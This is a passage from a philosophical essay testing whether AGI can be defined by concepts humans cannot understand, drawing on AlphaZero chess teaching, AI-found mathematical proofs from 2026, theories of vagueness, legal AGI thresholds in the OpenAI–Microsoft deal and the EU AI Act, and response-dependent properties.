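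| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal version prints 7 of 15 for the last score, but the gain of 6 percentage points that it reports and the preprint's figure of 44% both fit 7 of 16.)

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the same square. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better because the pawn advance has exposed Black's king, and would otherwise be lost. The player who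 studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterward.

Teaching was less successful with a concept that involved giving up material to gain space. In one puzzle after the lesson, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. According to the preprint, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

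The evidence that the players learned these particular concepts is still weak. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so the players may have improved through practice or because the later puzzles were easier. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted players to look for strange moves in general. The reported standard error also looks too small. The journal version gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if scores rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts is at least 0.32, and the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

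It is also unclear how well anyone understands the concepts. Schut and colleagues admit they cannot say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A player who finds the right move more often has learned to use an idea but may be unable to state it, just as many native speakers cannot explain the grammar they use.

### Why teachable concepts trouble both sides

If the players did learn AlphaZero's concepts, that is a problem for the criterion. Olah's curve predicts alien concepts above the human level, and AlphaZero is far above that level in chess, yet people apparently learned some of its concepts from a short lesson with no verbal explanation. The problem is worse if "incomprehensible" means only that nobody has understood the concepts yet, because AlphaZero would then have been AGI until the grandmasters learned them.

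Critics of the criterion would like to use AlphaZero as a counterexample, a narrow system with ideas beyond human reach. Concepts that people can be taught don't support that claim. Neither do the five concepts on which the players did not improve, because four puzzles and a brief lesson are far too little to show that a person could never learn them.

The study was also not designed to find unteachable concepts, because the researchers kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. A concept that could not be taught at all would probably never have reached the players. The result shows that humans can learn some of a superhuman system's new concepts, but it gives no estimate of how many they cannot learn.

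### General intelligence with shared concepts

The claim that AGI requires abstractions no human can understand has a more obvious problem because it would exclude human beings, the standard example of general intelligence. People learn their concepts from one another, and even when they cannot put a skill into words, such as recognizing a face, other people have the same skill or can acquire it.

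If defenders reply that the criterion applies only to machines, they must classify a versatile engineer as general and a machine with exactly the same abilities and concepts as narrow.

No one has built such a machine, but the AI proofs of 2026 offer evidence from real systems. Several came from broad language models and answered questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. If superhuman results required superhuman concepts, people should have had great trouble following these proofs.

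### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Mathematicians compute the Jacobian determinant to see whether such a function flattens or folds space near a point. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that the conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can always undo the first. Several famous mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain errors.

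In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude Fable 5 about the conjecture, and it found a counterexample. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reproduces Alpöge's post, which gives a function that turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
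- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is always −2. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). No function can undo this, because it could not tell which of the three inputs to return. A reader with a pocket calculator can confirm the three outputs in a few minutes. (The two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open.)

Anyone can follow the result, but it explains very little. *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, in The Week, quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that it "tells us essentially nothing". There are very many polynomials, and machines can check more of them than people can. On this view, the formula is like a winning move from a tablebase, which is easy to verify but doesn't show anyone how to find the next one.

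### Proofs that mathematicians can read

Two other results from 2026 contain more of an argument. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square form four such pairs, and squeezing the square into a diamond whose short diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the maximum can grow as n increases. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with arrangements of points built using class field towers, a tool from a distant part of number theory.

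Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day, in which they checked the machine's argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. They had to discuss and simplify the argument first. Park reports that one of them, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, would have recommended the result to the field's leading journal without hesitation. Computers had more difficulty checking the proof. One attempt to write it in a form that a machine could check failed because the available libraries lacked the necessary number theory. Another succeeded only by assuming two deep theorems that mathematicians had proved long ago. The Pythagorean triples proof is the opposite case, since computers check it easily but no person can read it.

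On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal Claude model. An operator, in this problem, is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When someone rotates ordinary space around a vertical axis, for example, the axis is invariant, and so is the horizontal plane through the center. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. (They required that the operator stretch no vector by more than some fixed factor, and that the subspace contain its own limit points.)

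Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method. Claude joined larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, using operators that turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. One example is the rule that changes (a, b, c) into (0, a, b), which gives (0, 0, 0) after three steps. Small adjustments then let Claude take a limit, which is an operator on the infinite-dimensional space.

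Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself also rebuilt the formal version, which three independent proof checkers accepted. Their acceptance establishes that the proof is correct, but checkers can accept a proof that nobody can read, so the researchers' work on the argument is better evidence that people can follow it.

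A readable proof does not reveal how the model found it. Claude might have used internal patterns that no person could learn and then written up the result in standard terms, just as a chess player can justify a move that first came as a hunch. These cases therefore do not rule out that the models use abstractions people cannot understand, but they show that solving a problem that no human expert could solve need not involve an idea beyond human understanding. Reports on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof focus more on the effort behind it. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), thousands of AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, though a long search can still produce a short argument.

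### Solving and understanding

Three days after that announcement, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medalists had signed. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but they objected to using such problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had a new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies announce results faster than people can do this work, mathematics may accumulate true statements that nobody understands.

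The signatories were worried about time, credit and whether mathematicians would be willing to explain AI proofs; they did not argue that people are unable to understand them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that human mathematics has already grown beyond what one person can fully take in. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages. Nguyen expects that interpreting some AI proofs may also take "a village of mathematicians", and does not think this is necessarily a flaw.

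Their distinction between solving and understanding is a good one, but it does not match the one between narrow and general AI. A narrow SAT solver settled the question about Pythagorean triples without giving anyone much insight, and a broad language model did the same for the Jacobian conjecture. Experts could learn from the argument that disproved Erdős's conjecture, and also from the small network that added numbers by rotating them.

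### Adding breadth to the criterion

The table sorts the cases by breadth and by whether people can understand them. If the comprehension criterion were correct, only the top left and bottom right cells could have entries.

| | People can follow it | People cannot follow it, or have not learned to |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | the network that adds by rotation; the AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters learned | 500-move wins in tablebases; the Pythagorean triples proof; invisible patterns in picture classifiers |
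| **General, or at least broad** | human concepts; the 2026 proofs by language models | a superintelligence with unteachable concepts (hypothetical) |

The entries differ in kind and in strength. Those in the top right are outputs or patterns that someone may eventually learn to follow, and the proofs in the bottom left came from models whose inner workings are still partly unknown. But human beings belong in the bottom left under any interpretation.

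A defender of the criterion can narrow it so that an incomprehensible concept counts only if nobody could ever learn it and it belongs to a broad system. This excludes every case in the top right, because tablebases, SAT solvers and picture classifiers are not broad and so would not be AGI even if they contained concepts nobody could learn.

The new criterion excludes opaque narrow systems by breadth alone. A tester applying the criterion to a picture classifier finds that the classifier can do only one kind of task and stops there, whether or not people understand its patterns. Comprehension matters only after a system has passed the breadth test, so it does not help separate the system from narrow AI. The tester also still has to decide which tasks count and how many are enough, decisions that the comprehension criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

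The remaining condition only separates broad systems that have an unteachable concept from those that do not. This difference might matter, for example because engineers could more easily inspect a system whose concepts people can all learn. But it would be odd to call such a system narrow.

A more careful defender might require the concept, rather than the system, to be broad. Nobody could be able to learn it, and it would have to be useful in many unrelated fields, like the hypothetical "broken expectation" pattern that was active in dialogue, music and law. No picture classifier could have such a concept, and a system that did would have to be fairly broad. But it would be broad because the concept works in so many fields. A concept that people could learn in an afternoon would show the same breadth if it worked in all of them.

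## The objection that the boundary is vague and gradual

A defender who adds breadth to the comprehension criterion must draw a line on two scales. A concept can be useful in three fields or thirty, and a person can take an hour or eighty years to learn it. A common objection, also raised against nearly every other definition of AGI, is that any such line would be vague or arbitrary. This objection usually combines three complaints that need different answers.

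A term is vague if it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. A man with two thousand hairs may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and an exact count doesn't help. A change is gradual if the underlying quantity rises without a jump. When a subject has many dimensions, there is no single quantity on which to draw a line.

Each of these can occur without the other two. A person's age rises gradually, but the right to vote begins on an exact birthday, so nobody is a borderline voter. A virus is a borderline case of a living thing because it has genes but cannot reproduce by itself, even though there is no smooth scale from stones to bacteria. A decathlon has ten events with no natural common measure, but the official points tables determine the winner exactly.

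### A series of models

Vague terms lead to the sorites paradox, an old puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts from the obvious truth that a million grains can form a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

The same argument works for AI. Suppose a company saves a copy of a model after each of a million small steps of training. The first copy produces gibberish, and the last can do any office job as well as a professional.

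1. The first copy is not AGI.
2. If one copy is not AGI, neither is the next, because a single step of training changes too little for any test to detect.
3. So the last copy is not AGI.

Someone who starts from the other end can "prove" that the gibberish is AGI. The comprehension criterion has the same problem. People can learn a concept that takes an hour of study, so they can surely learn one that takes a second longer. Repeating that step about 10.5 billion times leads to the conclusion that people can learn a concept that takes a thousand years of eight-hour days.

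According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, a sorites argument needs a finite series of values, ordered along a dimension that decides whether the term applies. This requirement helps separate vagueness from the problem of many dimensions. Nobody can put all AI systems into one such series, because a chess program and a translation program do different things, and neither is further along than the other. But one can hold most of a system's abilities fixed and vary a single one, such as how many days it remembers a conversation. A term can therefore be vague and also depend on many dimensions.

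Mahtani names three of the most popular theories of vagueness, and each implies that the second step is flawed. On the epistemic theory, one particular step of training turns the model into AGI, but nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists say there are many acceptable ways to make "AGI" exact, and that a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Every exact version has a first copy that qualifies, so it is true that some copy is the first, although this is not true of any particular copy. Degree theorists think truth comes in degrees, so "copy 500,000 is AGI" could be half true. On their view, each use of the second step is very nearly true, but the shortfalls add up over a million steps.

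These theories all have odd consequences. An epistemic theorist, for instance, has to explain what could fix a boundary that nobody knows about. But none of their supporters concludes that the first copy and the last are alike. Noon differs from midnight even though nobody can name the second at which day becomes night. When people need an exact line, they choose one. For example, civil twilight ends when the center of the sun is six degrees below the horizon, and some laws about headlights and aircraft depend on that moment.

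A vague boundary can therefore mark a real difference, but it causes problems when the things people most want to classify lie near it. Toner thinks the best AI systems are now near it. That is a good reason for people to say what they mean by "AGI", but not a reason to think a spam filter and a versatile engineer differ only in name.

### Whether generality has a threshold

Ruthenis, who defined general intelligence as the capacity to build new abstractions and plan with them, denies that the change is gradual. In his view a system either has this capacity or lacks it, "with nothing in-between". He argues by analogy with Turing-completeness, the property on which he also based his claim that people can in principle comprehend anything:

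1. Some abilities are all-or-nothing. A Turing-complete system can model every other computable system, and a system that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot.
2. Human thought is Turing-complete.
3. Any general agent needs this ability.
4. It also needs a way of planning that works with whatever model it has just built.
5. A system either has both or lacks at least one of them, so general intelligence is all-or-nothing as well.

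Ruthenis expected a system's abilities to rise steeply once it had both, because it could then build new abstractions on top of its own.

As evidence, he pointed out that people can work out why animals do what they do. If minds had no threshold of generality, he would expect an octopus to carry out plans that regularly worked but that no person could understand. This argument also connects comprehension with generality, but in the opposite direction from the comprehension criterion. Humans count as general because of what they can understand, and an octopus would not become more general by baffling everyone.

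One reader of his post objected that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. A computer with only one kind of instruction can reach it, and so can Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. If general intelligence is similar, some neural networks of the 1990s may already have met the requirements, and there is no later threshold to cross. The same reader noted that engineers had combined planning programs with ordinary computers, which are Turing-complete apart from their finite memory, for decades. Practical approximations of AIXI, which plans with every computable model, had not brought correspondingly large improvements.

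Ruthenis accepted that the bar is low but answered that a general planner also needs a critical mass of concepts and rules of thumb. This makes his view more plausible, but it also makes the threshold less sharp, because a system can have more or fewer concepts.

Another reader could object that Turing-complete minds differ clearly from lesser ones only if we imagine infinite memory and speed, and that actual minds vary widely in ability with no obvious gap. This objection seems to me the most damaging one.

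The first premise gives a sharp boundary only if memory is unlimited, since every real system can carry out some computations and is too small for others. Ruthenis calls such limits merely quantitative, but a gradual scale consists of quantitative limits.

One reader predicted that a good test would find a modest amount of fluid intelligence in the language models of 2023, which would then rise more or less continuously. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup fit this prediction fairly well. They rose from under 1% to about 70% in eight months, but they passed through values in between, and the squared ratio in the scoring formula made the rise steeper.

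Sharp thresholds and gradual progress can also go together, as another reader showed with a geometric series:

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … = a/(1 − r)

The total is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total is infinite. One could read r as the average number of further ideas to which each new idea leads. Below 1, every chain of ideas eventually ends, though the chains get longer as r rises. The threshold at 1 is real, but an observer would see large gains in the total well before r reached it.

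Ruthenis conceded that his threshold might not show in behavior. When the general part of a system first forms, it may have little computing power, and the system's older habits may usually override it, so that its contribution is "a rounding error". He compared this with early humans, who had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilizations. He also considered testing a model by giving it only the knowledge of some past year and asking it to make later discoveries. The model might succeed over a short gap by combining known ideas, but over a gap as long as 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too. He did not know how to choose a gap in between.

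So even if Ruthenis is right, his boundary is exact but hidden, much like the one in the epistemic theory of vagueness, though better interpretability tools might one day reveal his.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single line from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They build on Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems", far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight the great many possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different number.

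A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in memory, and system B scores 50 and 60. If mathematics has weight w and memory has weight 1 − w, the totals are

A: 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

B: 50w + 60(1 − w) = 60 − 10w

A ranks above B if w is more than 3/7, or about 43%, and below B if w is less. Further tests of either system would not show which weight is right.

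Chilson and Schwitzgebel would therefore drop the scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They write that all intelligences are narrow in some ways and that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". For example, people cannot sense electric fields in water or pursue most of their plans at the bottom of the sea.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against precise rankings but less well against the distinction itself. A system that scored 95 in mathematics and 70 in memory would beat both A and B under every possible weighting. Many comparisons between narrow and general systems are nearly as one-sided. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant this when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Having many dimensions makes some pairs of systems impossible to rank, but not all.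 GPT-6 Astra and a human professional may be one such pair.

Anthony Aguirre shares their premises but keeps the labels. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, he writes that people differ too much for there to be a single human level, and that an AI can be far beyond people in one respect and far behind in another. He treats his categories as points along continuous spectra, but considers them worth naming because AI would affect society very differently at each one. His "full" AGI matches top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which he admits no human could do.

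Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that people easily fail to see what an unfamiliar mind is doing. This does not by itself support the comprehension criterion, because they treat familiarity as similarity to "us", separate from generality. They consider octopuses stranger than dogs without suggesting that octopuses are more general. A system can be strange and narrow, as a picture classifier is, or strange and broad.

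The term "AGI" has also become harder to use as AI has improved, partly because the boundary has many dimensions. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared pursuing AGI to driving towards the Bay Area, which is a clear target from afar and an ambiguous one close up. A driver leaving Chicago can simply head west. Near the coast, San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose lie in different directions, and a more exact border for the Bay Area would not help the driver choose among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier told TRT World that differences between definitions mattered little when AGI was far away, but that details come into view as one gets closer.

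### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract. The programmer Simon Willison traces its history in the blog post *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The companies therefore needed to know when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

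According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion profit test makes sense as protection for investors, because it keeps the technology available to Microsoft until the investors can expect their money. But it does not reliably separate narrow AI from AGI. A program that could only do advertising would pass if it were profitable enough. General systems might fail if several companies had equally capable ones, because competition could push prices too low for any of them to earn $100 billion. The test was also less exact than the figure suggests, because somebody would have had to judge whether a system was *able* to earn profits that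 it had not yet earned.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Several terms depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would last until AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

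Unlike a profit figure, a panel can weigh many abilities at once, and it reaches a definite verdict even in a borderline case. But the verdict would depend on who sat on the panel. Walsh and Forrester looked at the same model in September 2026 and reached opposite conclusions, so a panel of people like them would have had to vote.

No panel ever had to decide. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. The companies had replaced a disputed boundary with dates and a sum of money, which anyone can check. When Brockman spoke of the AGI era five months later,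 OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act draws a line for a different purpose. It places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", a class that includes many systems far short of AGI. These companies must, for example, document how they trained a model and have a policy on copyright. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which leaves many borderline cases.

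The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission could not feasibly list the required tasks and wanted conditions that companies could check easily. It therefore chose to count the arithmetic operations used in training, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

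Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or small piece of data. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³

The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had put the line at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ because the models below that figure among its examples came from academic and non-profit researchers, who were not the intended targets. A company whose model fell between the two figures thus left the class without changing the model. Even the higher line is low by industry standards. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much computation.

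The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and gives examples of how it can mislead. A model that only transcribes speech could use 10²⁴ FLOP and generate text, so it would meet the criterion, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it does only one kind of task. A model that met neither condition could still belong to the class if it was broad enough. Classification in hard cases therefore depends on the vague phrase about a wide range of tasks, and the computation threshold only lets most companies avoid arguing about what that phrase means.

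*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case: ESM3, a model that designs proteins and predicts their structure and function. The paper reports that ESM3 used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, but the model produces no human language and so falls outside the class. The paper gives this figure for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, but it almost certainly belongs to the largest, with 98 billion. By the rule of thumb above, the smallest version would have needed about 165 passes through its 771 billion tokens to use that much compute. Nothing in the Act settles whether a wide range of tasks within biology is wide enough to make a model general-purpose.

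Qureshi and colleagues want the Act to cover ESM3 because it might help someone develop a biological weapon. That is a reason to regulate the model, but it doesn't make the model general. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and only general-purpose models can be in that group, so a dangerous model can escape those duties if it is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

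The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that this figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. California set its threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶ FLOP (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore in the top class under the EU's rule but not under California's. Schwab and colleagues also studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, and found that three-quarters of the binding legal instruments there do not define general-purpose AI. The definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy documents, which have little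 legal effect.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the 10²³ figure was still current in July 2026 and that the Commission could impose fines from August 2, so more now depends on the EU's definition. An exact number suits a law because a company should be able to find out in advance whether the law applies to it. But the number is exact because it measures computation, which is easy to count, rather than breadth. It therefore misclassifies narrow systems that use a lot of computation and broad systems that use little.

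### Whether the comprehension criterion is vaguer than its rivals

Definitions that depend on breadth have many borderline cases. Morris and colleagues, for example, leave open what share of cognitive tasks a general system must master. The comprehension criterion also has borderline cases, which concern what counts as understanding.

The comprehension criterion avoids a list of tasks, but the complaints about gradual change and many dimensions still apply to it, because understanding also comes in degrees and has several dimensions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. It would be odd to say either that they fully understood the concepts or that they learned nothing. Some players apparently learned to use a concept that nobody could state in words. Conversely, a researcher might be able to write down the formula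 for a pattern in an image classifier but not recognize the pattern in a photograph.

Defenders of the comprehension criterion could remove most of this vagueness by stipulating, for example, that a concept is beyond human comprehension if nobody who studies it for ten years can predict at least 90% of new cases. This rule would be about as exact as a voting age, and no more arbitrary than a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. In principle, the criterion need not be much vaguer than its rivals.

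In practice it is much harder to apply. Once people have agreed on a list of tasks, they can test a system on them in weeks or months. A ten-year course would be needed for each suspicious concept, and if every student failed, a better teacher might still succeed. The table compares what people can currently say about some familiar cases:

| System | Is it broad? | Does it have a concept that nobody could learn in a lifetime? |
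|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | No | Unknown |
| A picture classifier that uses invisible patterns | No | Unknown |
| AlphaZero | No | Unknown, though players seem to have learned some of its concepts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Disputed | Unknown |
| A versatile engineer | Yes | No |

Further facts might settle most of the unknowns in the right-hand column, so they are not strictly cases of vagueness, but they are still a serious weakness. A disputed case such as Astra does not stop anyone from seeing that a spam filter is narrow, but the comprehension criterion puts even the easy cases in doubt. To classify the spam filter as narrow, someone would have to show that people could learn every abstraction it uses. The criterion gives a clear answer only for the engineer, whom it misclassifies unless it is limited to machines.

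## The objection that the test depends on who is trying to understand

Suppose researchers found out, for every spam filter and chess program, whether it has a concept that nobody could learn. Each answer would describe the people who had tried to learn as well as the program. Critics can turn this into an argument against the comprehension criterion:

1. Whether a system is AGI depends only on the system.
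2. Whether people can understand its abstractions depends on the people too.
3. So a lack of human understanding cannot be what makes a system AGI.

A machine might do all the work of an engineering firm using a concept that nobody has understood. If "incomprehensible" means "not yet understood", the machine stops being AGI on the day a mathematician publishes a clear explanation of the concept, even though its weights and its work haven't changed. It would become AGI again if everyone forgot the explanation.

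Philosophers say that something undergoes a Cambridge change when it gains or loses a property without changing in itself. For example, Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died, even though she was not in the room. Under this test, a machine could likewise become AGI or stop being AGI because people's understanding of it changed. People accept this about the word "widow", but most expect "AGI" to describe the machine itself.

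The stricter wording, under which nobody *can* understand the concept, handles the case in Oslo but still depends on people. If humans died out, nobody could understand any concept, so a spam filter still running on an abstraction of its own would count as AGI. To avoid this, a defender has to specify which people the criterion means, such as those alive in 2026.

### Money, boulders and minds

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because many facts about things depend on people. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls a feature observer-relative if it depends on us for its existence and observer-independent if it does not. As a rough test, he asks whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. Gravity between the earth and the moon could have, but a twenty-dollar bill could not have been money, because its paper and ink are money only if people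 treat them as money. The test is only rough because a thought also needs a conscious being, yet it is observer-independent, since a person has the thought whatever anyone else believes about it.

Observer-relative facts need not be matters of opinion. Searle considers it a matter of opinion whether Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens, but someone who denies that a twenty-dollar bill is worth twenty dollars is wrong.

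People's attitudes make a bill money, but they cannot make a concept too hard to learn. An incomprehensible concept is more like a boulder that nobody can lift. Whether people can lift the boulder depends on their strength as well as its weight, but they cannot make it liftable by agreeing that it is.

Searle would not define intelligence by how observers respond. He thinks real minds exist independently of observers, while even being a digital computer depends on an observer. *Searle's Argument* quotes him explaining that someone has to assign "a syntactical interpretation" to a machine's physical features, that is, to read its voltages as symbols. Hibbard (2014) reports in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* that Searle, reviewing a book on superintelligence in 2014, wrote that such machines would have "literally speaking, no intelligence". So Searle can accept the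 critics' first premise for minds, but his reasons do not help them much, because most definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do and leave open whether it has a mind.

### Intelligence compared with color

Turing's remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept" suggests a way to reject the premise. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, interprets him as holding that intelligence is response-dependent, meaning that the concept itself involves how observers respond. Some philosophers say this of color. On their account, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. The light it reflects helps explain why it looks red but does not by itself make it red.

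In Proudfoot's version for machines, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that allows questions on almost any subject. The word "average" excludes AI experts as interrogators, and "in the actual world" excludes an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table too large to exist. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the game.

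This would make it acceptable to mention observers in a definition of intelligence, but it does not support the comprehension criterion. Turing's interrogator has to find the machine intelligent, and people can find a machine intelligent when they understand it fairly well, or fail to when it baffles them. Proudfoot also leaves out experts, whereas a defender of the comprehension criterion needs them as observers, since the general public cannot follow most software.

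*Response-Dependence Theories*, an encyclopedia entry, describes another account of color. "Red" may name a physical property, such as the proportion of each wavelength that a surface reflects. People's experiences explain how the word came to name that property, but the surface has the property even in the dark. A defender of the test could similarly say that people's bafflement draws attention to some internal property of certain machines, and that "AGI" names that property. The machine in Oslo would then still be AGI after the explanation appeared.

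This works only if the machines that baffle people share a relevant property, and there is little sign that they do. The drug network's score might baffle people because it has billions of terms, while a picture classifier might baffle them because it uses patterns that human eyes cannot detect. If researchers did find a shared property, they could test for it directly, without asking who understands the machine.

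### Poisons and antidotes

A property can be defined in relation to people without being arbitrary. Smith, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, lists "believable", "memorable" and "lovable" among words that seem to describe a thing by its relation to a response. "Understandable" and "visible" follow the same pattern. Bees see some ultraviolet light that people cannot, so whether light is visible depends on the kind of eye. But physicists can measure which wavelengths a normal human eye detects, and those wavelengths stay visible in the usual sense when someone goes blind.

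"Poisonous" is relative in the same way. Theobromine, a chemical in chocolate, can kill a dog at a dose per kilogram that would do a person little harm. Whether it is poisonous depends on who eats it and how much, but once those are specified, the answer is a matter of biology. The philosopher Yates analyzes response-dependent properties as dispositions to cause responses in us, and remarks that these dispositions are not obviously less real than the disposition of like charges to repel each other.

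Antidotes raise the same problem as the explanation from Lima. Doctors can treat methanol poisoning, but methanol is still poisonous, because the word refers to what it does to an untreated person. A defender could say that a concept is likewise incomprehensible if people cannot grasp it without an explanation. But people learn almost everything from explanations, so this standard would make calculus incomprehensible to nearly everyone who has learned it.

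These examples refute the critics' first premise as a general rule about properties. But critics do not need such a broad rule, because a narrower argument about generality leads to the same conclusion:

1. Two systems that can learn and do exactly the same things, equally well, are equally general.
2. People may be able to understand the abstractions of one such system and not those of the other.
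3. So whether people can understand a system's abstractions does not determine whether it is general.

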